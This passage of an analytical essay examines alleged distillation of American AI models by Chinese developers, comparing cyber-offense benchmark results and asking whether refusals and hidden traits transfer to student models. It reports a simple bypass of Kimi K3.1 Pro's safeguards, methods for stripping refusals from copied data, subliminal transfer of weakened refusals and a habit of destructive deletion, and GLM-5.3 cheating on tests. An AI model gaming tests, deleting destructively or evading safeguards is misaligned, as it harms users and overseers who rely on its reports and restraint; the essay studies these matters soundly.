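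CNAS argues that even a third of the copied text would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". A third would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or eight to 21 times as much, which is about one order of magnitude. More importantly, the companies took unequal shares, and DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the exchanges. At Lambert's rate, its share is 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data, while MiniMax's is more than 120 billion.

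So the alleged amounts of copying range from some that might not matter much to some that probably would. A few billion tokens of good reasoning traces could still improve a model, as the experiments with far smaller sets showed. At the same rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain between 1.4 and 3.8 trillion tokens, enough to matter even in pretraining. However, ClawBeat reports that some of the accused companies secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude, and much of that traffic could be ordinary questions that teach a student model little.

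The companies that describe the threat also have reasons to call it large. In its February announcement, Anthropic wrote that rapid Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and used this as an argument for restricting chip exports. It gave no measurement of that part. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the later disclosures don't quantify what distillation contributes to Chinese AI either, though they count campaigns and exchanges.

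### What Kimi K3 could do

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Within a week, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested it on ExploitBench and on a simulated attack called The Last Ones. The simulation starts with the model already inside a company's network, where it must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines. The institutes estimate that a human expert would need 20 hours.

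The table combines results from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) with the more exact scores in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2 was the most capable downloadable model for security work before Kimi K3.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
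| Flaws exploited to the point of running any code, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed, out of 10 | Not reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

A score of 32.2% is about what a model would get by triggering every flaw and going no further. The leading US models averaged about 12 of the 16 flags. Kimi K3 did better in the network attack, and its one complete run shows it could carry out a long attack on a poorly defended network. The simulation has no defenders, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty.

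The US scores come from versions the public can't use, because the institutes switched off system-level safeguards so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. The 76.2% is also an average over several models, so it isn't exactly the score of Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3's alleged teacher. Still, the difference is so large that Kimi K3 clearly lacked the exploit skills of the best US models.

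Moonshot had little time to copy Fable 5, which Anthropic announced on June 9, 2026, about five weeks before Moonshot released Kimi K3. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) does mention one case of illicit distillation that involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model. If Moonshot did use Fable 5, that model's text probably entered late in training, with limited time left to learn from it.

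### Was the attack work missing from the copied text?

The Decoder attributes Kimi K3's weakness to Anthropic's safety classifiers. They block advanced requests for attacks, so a developer that copies Claude would collect many examples of programming, general knowledge and tool use but very few of exploit writing. A model trained on them would do well on ordinary benchmarks and badly on ExploitBench. The Decoder also argues that the institutes' results support this account, because the safeguards they switched off had hidden the same skills that Kimi K3 lacks.

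Switching off the safeguards showed that the US models had skills a copier would struggle to collect, but it didn't show that Kimi K3 lacks those skills because they were hard to collect. Kimi K3 might also have been trained with less reinforcement learning on security tasks or less computing power, or the testers might not have brought out its full abilities.

If missing data were the main cause, a copied model should fall behind its alleged teachers mostly on the work that safeguards block. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 16, allows a test of this. According to Axios, the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had distilled the model from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The scores below come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

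| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build exploits for V8 flaws | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| CTF-Archive | Solve hacking-competition puzzles | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported software problems | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| FrontierScience | Answer olympiad science questions | 74.5% | 79.5% | 79.0% |
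| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve competition maths problems | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100.0% |

The top and bottom rows fit The Decoder's account well: GLM-5.2 was about level with its alleged teachers in maths and got little more than half their score on exploits. PortBench, which tests rewriting programs in a different language, fits it badly. GLM-5.2 was 19 points behind Opus 4.8 and 36 behind GPT-5.5 on that test, compared with 17 and 19 points on ExploitBench. There is no safety reason for a classifier to block requests for this kind of rewriting, so a copier could have collected as many examples as it liked.

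PortBench and ExploitBench also both require a model to keep a long piece of work on track, and one early mistake can ruin what follows. PortBench is private, so developers can't train for it, whereas the maths and science tests are public and nearly solved. A generally weaker model would score about as well as a stronger one on the easy tests and fall behind on the hard ones, regardless of what its training text left out.

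Kimi K3's zero on the last stage of ExploitBench is also weaker evidence than it seems, because that stage is hard for all but the very best models. When Lee and Brumley ran the benchmark in May, publicly available models almost never reached it.

An independent test found that Kimi K3 had considerable offensive security skills. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the AI security company Irregular, reports that the model solved several short tasks involving browser exploitation, memory corruption and forged certificates, often by adapting publicly known techniques to an unfamiliar setting. It was also the first downloadable model in Irregular's tests to solve a task on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. But it solved nothing on FrontierCyber, where a model has to find flaws in real targets and prove they exist.

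Irregular concludes that the gap to the best closed models lies less in basic security knowledge than in reliability over long tasks, including the ability to recover from setbacks. This counts against a simple version of the missing-data account. A student can learn exploit techniques from the public internet even if its teacher refuses to provide them. But the internet rarely contains a full record of someone working through a difficult exploit, including the failed attempts, and the teacher's safeguards would keep a copier from getting one there too. The account could still be right in a subtler form, in which the student lacks examples of sustained attack work.

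In OpenAI's controlled test, full traces of programming and defensive work led to better attack scores than summaries of the same work. A copier can therefore get somewhat better at writing exploits even if the teacher doesn't write any, which also makes the account harder to accept in full.

Poor elicitation, meaning that testers fail to draw out a model's full ability, probably explains only a little of the 44-point gap. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's maths scores were only 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and the British institute thinks its setup underestimates downloadable models only slightly. Moonshot's hosting arrangements also limited which tests the two institutes could run on Kimi K3.

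A shortage of computing power doesn't obviously explain it either. Kimi K3 is very large, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to Irregular, and a much smaller Chinese model soon overtook it.

### When practice replaced copying

That model was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on August 14, 2026. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says it has 320 billion parameters. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* says Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4%, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. If Z.ai's test resembles the institutes', GLM-5.3 scored 22 points above Kimi K3 and about 30 above GLM-5.2. The test settings may not differ much, because the institutes' figure for the leading US models (76.2%) is close to Z.ai's figure for Mythos 5.

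According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the stages after pretraining. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws by letting it practise security tasks in controlled environments. GLM-5.2's base model could therefore support much stronger exploit skills than GLM-5.2 had, but Z.ai hadn't yet trained them.

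The improvement also appears in tests that Z.ai did not run. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This agrees with the rise on ExploitBench from 24.4% to 54.4%. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that the model could build complete exploits by itself, as Claude Mythos Preview could. Their employer, Anthropic, competes with Z.ai, but here it credited its rival with greater skill. CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable downloadable model.

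Irregular tested GLM-5.3 too. The model completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the company had recorded for a downloadable model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It still trailed the leading closed models. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model cheated in some of Irregular's other tests, breaking the instructions to get correct answers. The cheating didn't occur in the attack scenarios, but it is a reason for caution about any score based only on a final answer. ExploitBench is less prone to this problem because a grader checks whether the exploit actually gains control.

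From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, about two months of further post-training more than doubled the model's exploit skill, and by Z.ai's own account practice was a large part of that training. The comparison does not isolate the effect of practice, because post-training can include text from a teacher as well as the model's own attempts, and the accusations against Z.ai cover this period. Nobody outside the company knows how much copied text went into either model.

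The limits on access to American models also suggest that GLM-5.3 gained much of its skill through practice. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that defenders could fix flaws before attackers had similar models. Z.ai would have found it hard to collect that model's outputs in bulk, and the public versions of other American models restricted attack work. Yet GLM-5.3 gained the kind of skill that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. Copied programming and defensive work could have prepared it, but it probably had to learn the final stages of an attack by trying them. The Chinese team MopMonk AI had similarly raised another model's score on exploit writing without a stronger teacher.

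GLM-5.3 was better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, just above Mythos 5 (83.8%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%). On ExploitBench it was 24 points behind Mythos 5. The missing-data account would predict this pattern, because American models help users reproduce flaws, which is routine work for defenders, but refuse to write exploits for most users.

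Two simpler explanations are possible. Three models with almost the same CyberGym score may have solved nearly every solvable task in it, in which case the test no longer separates them. The later stages of an exploit, which turn a crash into something an attacker can use, are also much harder than causing the crash. noze notes that the CyberGym researchers needed 759 crashes to find nine confirmed, previously unknown flaws.

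### A model that beat its alleged teacher

In April 2026, before any of these results, the White House stated in a memorandum that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on some benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. The next day, Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true.

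Lebovic's example is GLM-5.1, which accusers say Z.ai distilled from Claude Opus 4.6. He tested both models on ten scenarios built from flaws his group had discovered, including an account takeover at a large American bank. The models had to find and exploit each flaw within 5 million or 25 million tokens. GLM-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, another alleged copy of Opus 4.6, both did better than Opus 4.6. Even a small Qwen model that can run on a laptop beat it in some scenarios.

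The test has an advantage over public benchmarks because its flaws were private, so neither model could have memorised them and a developer couldn't have trained towards the test. But it had only ten scenarios, and several seem to involve flaws in websites, judging by names such as "Storefront", "Portal" and "CMS". Exploiting a website often means noticing that it doesn't check who is making a request, while exploiting V8 means controlling what happens in a browser's memory, and a model can easily be better at one and worse at the other. If Lebovic used the public version of Opus 4.6, its safeguards may also have limited its performance.

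The GLM series did less well in broader tests. The British institute found that GLM-5.2, the successor to GLM-5.1, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on 70 short security tasks but did worse in the simulated network attack. GLM-5.1 is unlikely to be better than Opus 4.6 at security work in general if its successor is not.

If GLM-5.1 really did outperform its alleged teacher on this kind of task, that would be a good counterexample to the memorandum, because a copy would have exceeded the original on a task that matters. Lebovic draws this conclusion, and adds that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both still beat GLM-5.1. But the result would be much weaker evidence that copying transfers security skill. Imitation alone usually leaves a student somewhat below its teacher, so the further a model gets ahead of its alleged teacher, the less copying can explain its performance.

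The same reasoning applies more strongly to GLM-5.3. Its reported 54.4% on ExploitBench is well above what CAISI measured for its predecessor's alleged teachers, GPT-5.5 (40.7%) and Opus 4.8 (38.1%). Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, however, fell far short of their alleged teachers, which fits the memorandum's claim. The memorandum described a pattern that was common in the spring and summer of 2026 as if it always held.

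### How many months behind?

Another way to compare downloadable and closed models is to count the months between each downloadable model's release and that of the earliest closed model that performed as well. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts this lag at four to seven months for recent models, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

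| Downloadable model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short security tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short security tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

CAISI independently found GLM-5.2's security skills comparable to those of Opus 4.6. In the network attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that a model may stall like this because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan, and the results don't show which.

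The institute warned that its figures didn't show whether downloadable models would soon repeat the large jumps that closed models had made in April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. One downloadable model, GLM-5.3, appears to have done so. Z.ai announced it about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the two have comparable abilities in building exploits. Irregular's results show a similar delay on long attacks. Every publicly tested model scored zero on CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025, closed models began to solve tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 solved its first one that summer.

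When the best models improve quickly, a model that trails them by a few months can still be much less skilled. GLM-5.2 came out about two months after Mythos Preview, but in CAISI's tests it scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

We also can't tell from a short lag how the follower caught up. A developer that copied nothing would also trail the leaders if it had fewer chips and learned from their published methods. Copying always involves some delay because the teacher must exist first, but GLM-5.2's skills matched those of a model older than both of its alleged teachers. The lag shrank as the number of alleged exchanges grew from 16 million to more than 150 million, but over the same months developers everywhere were also putting far more effort into reinforcement learning for long tasks.

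### Why the scores don't isolate copying

As in OpenAI's experiment, we don't know what the same model would have scored without the copied text. Copying added 22 points if Kimi K3 would otherwise have scored 10% on ExploitBench, but two points if it would have scored 30%. The gap to the leading US models is 44 points in both cases.

The pattern of strengths and weaknesses doesn't settle whether copying occurred either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on software and science benchmarks than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. CNAS observes that one would expect this if their developers had copied the skills that are easiest to extract. One would also expect it if the developers had spent limited resources on the skills that customers pay for. Weak exploit writing may likewise reflect a lack of data or a lack of interest, and the weakness shrank after Z.ai took an interest.

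Comparing copiers with companies that didn't copy would help, but every downloadable model discussed here comes from an accused company. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai are on both the government's list and Anthropic's. No similar Chinese developer is above suspicion, so none can serve as a control.

Some evidence suggests that the amount of text taken from Claude is not the main factor in a model's security skill. In its February figures, Anthropic attributed about 80% of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 1% to DeepSeek, and did not mention Z.ai. Yet when the British institute chose the downloadable models most likely to lead in security, it picked one from Z.ai and one from DeepSeek. This evidence isn't strong, because the figures include only what Anthropic detected on its own service by February, and all of these companies may have had other teachers.

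CNAS argues the other side indirectly. It says the accused companies are capable and face fierce competition, so it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for them to put so much effort into copying that didn't benefit them. Its report also cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who urged Chinese AI companies to stop relying on shortcuts, and notes that China has a less developed industry for producing expert training data. The argument is partly persuasive, because developers can see their own training runs and evidently think a teacher's outputs are worth having. But they might want those outputs because they are cheaper than hiring experts to write examples and grade answers, even if their models could have acquired the same skills without them.

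## Do the teacher's refusals and hidden habits come along with its skills?

Developers also train their models to refuse some requests, such as requests to write malware. Companies that oppose unauthorised distillation often warn that copying transfers a model's abilities without these refusals. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that models built this way are "unlikely to retain those safeguards". The Frontier Model Forum says distilled models keep strong coding skills but learn "little, if any" of their teacher's safety training. Neither document gives a measurement. If the warning is right, a copied model could be more dangerous than its teacher despite being less capable.

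### How safeguards could get lost

Some safeguards never appear in the teacher's text. For example, when one of Anthropic's safety classifiers blocks a request, the copier gets no reply, so the student model has almost nothing to learn from.

Other safeguards are habits of the teacher, such as declining a request and explaining why. A student can learn refusals like any other text, but its training data may contain very few. A developer who wants a student that programs better will mostly send the teacher programming tasks, which rarely call for a refusal. Refusals also tend to use stock phrases, so a short program can find and delete most of those that do appear.

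Fine-tuning can also weaken the student's existing restraint. If hundreds of thousands of examples all show a model doing what the user asked, the student becomes more likely to comply in general. DeepSeek's distilled models may be an example. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that DeepSeek-R1 went through reinforcement learning with a safety grader trained on 106,000 prompts, while DeepSeek documented no safety training for the students. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested several of these students with harmful requests and found that distillation for reasoning had systematically weakened their safety.

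A student may not learn the teacher's restraint even when developers try to pass it on. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained three small models on a teacher's refusals, and afterward they were easier to trick. Two of the models became slightly safer than before when trained only on simple refusals, so the choice of examples was part of the problem. *DART* (2026) describes a student that learned its teacher's reasoning about when demographic differences matter, but not the unstated limits that kept the teacher's answers harmless.

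### What Kimi's safeguards show

Kimi K3 seems to fit the warning. US agencies accuse Moonshot of training it on text from Claude Fable 5. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack a network.

But the American models did the same work once the institutes had switched off their system-level safeguards. So at least part of what stops those models from writing exploits for the public is outside the models themselves, and even a perfect copy would have lacked it. The test doesn't show whether Kimi K3 also failed to learn Claude's own habit of refusing, or whether Moonshot chose not to teach it to refuse.

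Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, behaved very differently. It complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, although a simple bypass raised this to as much as 99.4% (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, 2026). Moonshot also tried to limit what the model could do by removing cyber-related data from its training text and reinforcement learning tasks, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026).

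The institutes gave Kimi K3 long tasks to carry out, while Struppek and colleagues sent requests to Kimi K3.1 Pro. The tests differed, but the same accused company released both models about three months apart. How readily a released model refuses probably depends more on what its developer chooses to train than on whether it copied another model.

### Students that became more careful

The 2023 copies of ChatGPT are the best-known evidence against the warning. Gudibande and colleagues tested them on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that can lead a model to write something offensive. The copies became less toxic as they trained on more ChatGPT text, because they learned to decline much as ChatGPT did. The researchers considered this a benefit of imitation, since a developer could get some of OpenAI's safety training without paying people to write examples.

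These copies differed from DeepSeek's students in both starting point and training data. They began as LLaMA base models, which had little tendency to refuse that training could remove. The researchers trained them on ordinary conversations, in which ChatGPT sometimes refused, while DeepSeek's samples were mostly reasoning problems. A polite refusal also consists largely of tone and stock phrases, which the 2023 copies learned very well. So a student can learn to refuse from its teacher's text, but only if the developer leaves the refusals in.

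A student can learn safer behavior even from a teacher in a different model family. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), one of DeepSeek's distilled models gained 25.3% in safety after training on data from Qwen3-8B, but its reasoning got worse.

Copying can also leave a model cautious in the wrong places. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary chat models. In one privacy attack, the distilled models leaked information 49.7% of the time, compared with 96.5% for the chat models. But they refused 32% of harmless moral questions, while the chat models refused almost none. When asked about events after their training data ended, the distilled models declined to answer only 8% of the time.

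### A preference hidden in numbers

In all of these cases, a reader could check whether the behaviour was in the training text. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can also acquire a trait that its training text never mentions. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. They turned a model into a teacher by telling it, for example, that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. They then gave it short lists of numbers and asked it to continue them, which it did 30,000 times. After discarding anything that wasn't a correctly formatted list of numbers, they kept 10,000 replies.

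Next they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these lists, without the instruction about owls. They also fine-tuned a control copy on lists from a model that had not been given that instruction. Then they asked both copies to name their favourite animal.

Qwen2.5-7B acquired many of its teachers' preferences, and the effect was strongest for politicians. The control copy named Donald Trump about 0.06% of the time, while the student of a Trump-loving teacher named him about 78% of the time. A simple statistical classifier trained on the number lists could barely tell a biased teacher's lists from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

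The effect was much less reliable than the Trump result suggests. It was weaker in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B. Qwen students chose three of the ten animals less often after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals. Training on the animal teachers' numbers also reduced the share of Qwen's replies that were valid answers from 99% to about half. Training on chess moves instead of numbers generally weakened the effect.

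### Why the two models usually need the same base

The theoretical explanation starts from the weights that the teacher and student share. Suppose that acquiring a trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d. Its output on any prompt then changes by about J d, where J records how strongly the output responds to each weight. If the student still has the original weights and trains to match the teacher's output, its weights move by a small multiple of JᵀJ d. To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher, multiply the student's movement by the teacher's:

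d · (JᵀJ d) = |J d|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about. For example, suppose a model has two weights, and the second controls its preference for owls. Training the teacher to prefer owls changes its weights by d = (−0.1, 0.5). On a number prompt, the output changes by J = (3, 1) per unit change in each weight, so the teacher's output changes by 3(−0.1) + 1(0.5) = 0.2. To match it, the student moves in the direction (0.6, 0.2). The first weight moves the wrong way, but the owl weight rises even though the student saw only numbers.

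A student that starts from different weights has a different J, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Even with a shared start, the argument covers only one small step towards the teacher's exact outputs. It doesn't establish how much of the trait the student will acquire over a long training run on sampled text.

Small networks that read handwritten digits provide a cleaner test. Researchers add extra outputs to the teacher that don't stand for any digit, then train the student to match only those. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), a student that shared its teacher's starting weights recognised 75% of digits, while one with different starting weights recognised 9.5%, about the same as guessing. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) tracked the training in a similar experiment. About 78% of steps moved the student towards the skill, but only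 very slightly (an average cosine of 0.0075, where 1 means exactly the right direction). The students still reached 55% accuracy on average.

In language models, a shared base matters a great deal but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) passed animal preferences through number lists between small models whose training histories they knew. They counted a run as successful if the student was more likely than any control student to choose the teacher's animal. The table shows the median rise in that probability across successful runs.

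| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, two different families | 14% | 2.5 points |

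A few mismatched pairs showed large effects, including a 61-point rise when the teacher and student differed in both starting weights and data order. The largest of these effects often came after long training that also made the student worse at ordinary language.

The findings contradict *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argues that teacher and student must share their starting weights. They also conflict with *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), which found no effect in three larger models when training adjusted all their weights instead of a small added set. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when adjusting all the weights, but in a model with only 160 million parameters. So it is unclear how much subliminal learning would occur if a company adjusted all of a large model's weights.

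Sharing a base model matters less when the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities. Using on-policy distillation, Tang and colleagues transferred a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The text the students trained on never mentioned bears, but the teacher could still give "bear" a high probability as the next word. Leaving animal names out of the training objective greatly reduced the transfer. Companies copying a rival's model usually have only its text, so they mostly can't use this method. However, Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary filtered prose, which can carry more meaning than lists of numbers.

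### Weaker refusals and a habit of deleting

The process that passes on a taste for owls can also make a student less safe. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) trained students on harmless answers from teachers with weakened refusals, and the students inherited up to 61% of the weakening. Each student had the same base model as its teacher. Students of unaltered teachers stayed almost as safe as before, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the drop in safety.

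In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks where deleting something was the right response, until it tended to delete things by default. They then had it write 400 plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and writing reports. A filter removed every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "delete", "wipe" or "purge". They trained a fresh copy of Llama on the remaining plans, which numbered between 64 and 245 in each of three training runs.

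The researchers tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling a suspicious file, which it could delete, archive or flag for review. They compared it with the original model and two control students. One control learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks, and the other from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks but with a reversible action in place of each deletion. In a second test, the researchers let the models investigate before acting and ran their commands.

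| Model | Destructive action first, single plan | Destructive action first, after a chance to investigate | Ended with something destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Control, random tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Control, reversible actions | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The paper's original abstract gave a deletion rate of 100%, against 5% for the original model, but those figures came from only 20 tasks. The revised rates are 35.5% and 1.2%. The 35.5% is an average of three training runs that varied widely, with rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%.

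Some of the rise in the single-plan test comes from the students learning to write short plans that go straight to one action, not from the teacher's habit of deleting. All the fine-tuned teachers wrote plans like this, and an agent that acts immediately will sometimes pick something destructive. When the students could investigate first, both controls' first actions stayed close to the original model's, but those of the deleting teacher's student didn't.

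It isn't clear how the habit got through. Another language model checked the filtered records for any hint of deletion and removed only one of 1,200, and the student's average deletion rate didn't fall. Filtering may itself have passed on the signal, because the deleting teacher's records survived for only some tasks. A reader could easily have noticed that the records were unusually short, but not that they came from a teacher that tended to delete things. In fact, the actions in them were slightly more cautious than those in the control's records.

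The habit also transferred less strongly to a student from a different model family. With Llama as the teacher and Qwen2.5-7B as the student, the rate of destructive first actions rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, but in one of the three runs it fell to 3.6%.

### A disposition is not a skill

The original Llama could already delete a file, which takes a single command. When it had only one harmless alternative, it chose the destructive action first 77% of the time. Training on the teacher's records therefore changed how often the student chose an action it could already take. The student's skills barely changed, as its score fell from 68.4% to 65.7% on general exam questions and rose from 70.4% to 73.2% on school maths.

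Writing an exploit takes a long series of correct decisions about a program the student may never have seen. Making the student slightly more likely to choose an option it already has can't teach it to make those decisions. The digit networks are a partial exception, because they learned a real skill from outputs unrelated to it. But they shared their teacher's starting weights, were trained on its exact output values and only had to tell ten digits apart. None of these experiments showed a language model learning a difficult skill from unrelated text.

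A student that learns from relevant text can also gain a teacher's skills without picking up all of its dispositions. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a form of distillation that kept the usual gains in skill while greatly reducing the transfer of an animal preference. In another experiment, the teachers habitually concealed a behaviour, and their students were much more likely to admit to it when asked. The aim was to make safe use of a teacher that might have bad intentions, but someone copying a model might use similar methods to take its skills without its caution.

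Hidden habits are most likely to spread among models with a common base, such as versions a company distils from its own model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) passed traits down a line of students and found that traits that reached the first student faded only slowly in later ones. Rival companies usually start from different base models, so a student like Kimi K3 would have had to learn mostly from the visible content of Claude's text. If the student in OpenAI's security experiment shared a base with its teacher, it may have absorbed more from the traces than a rival's model would.
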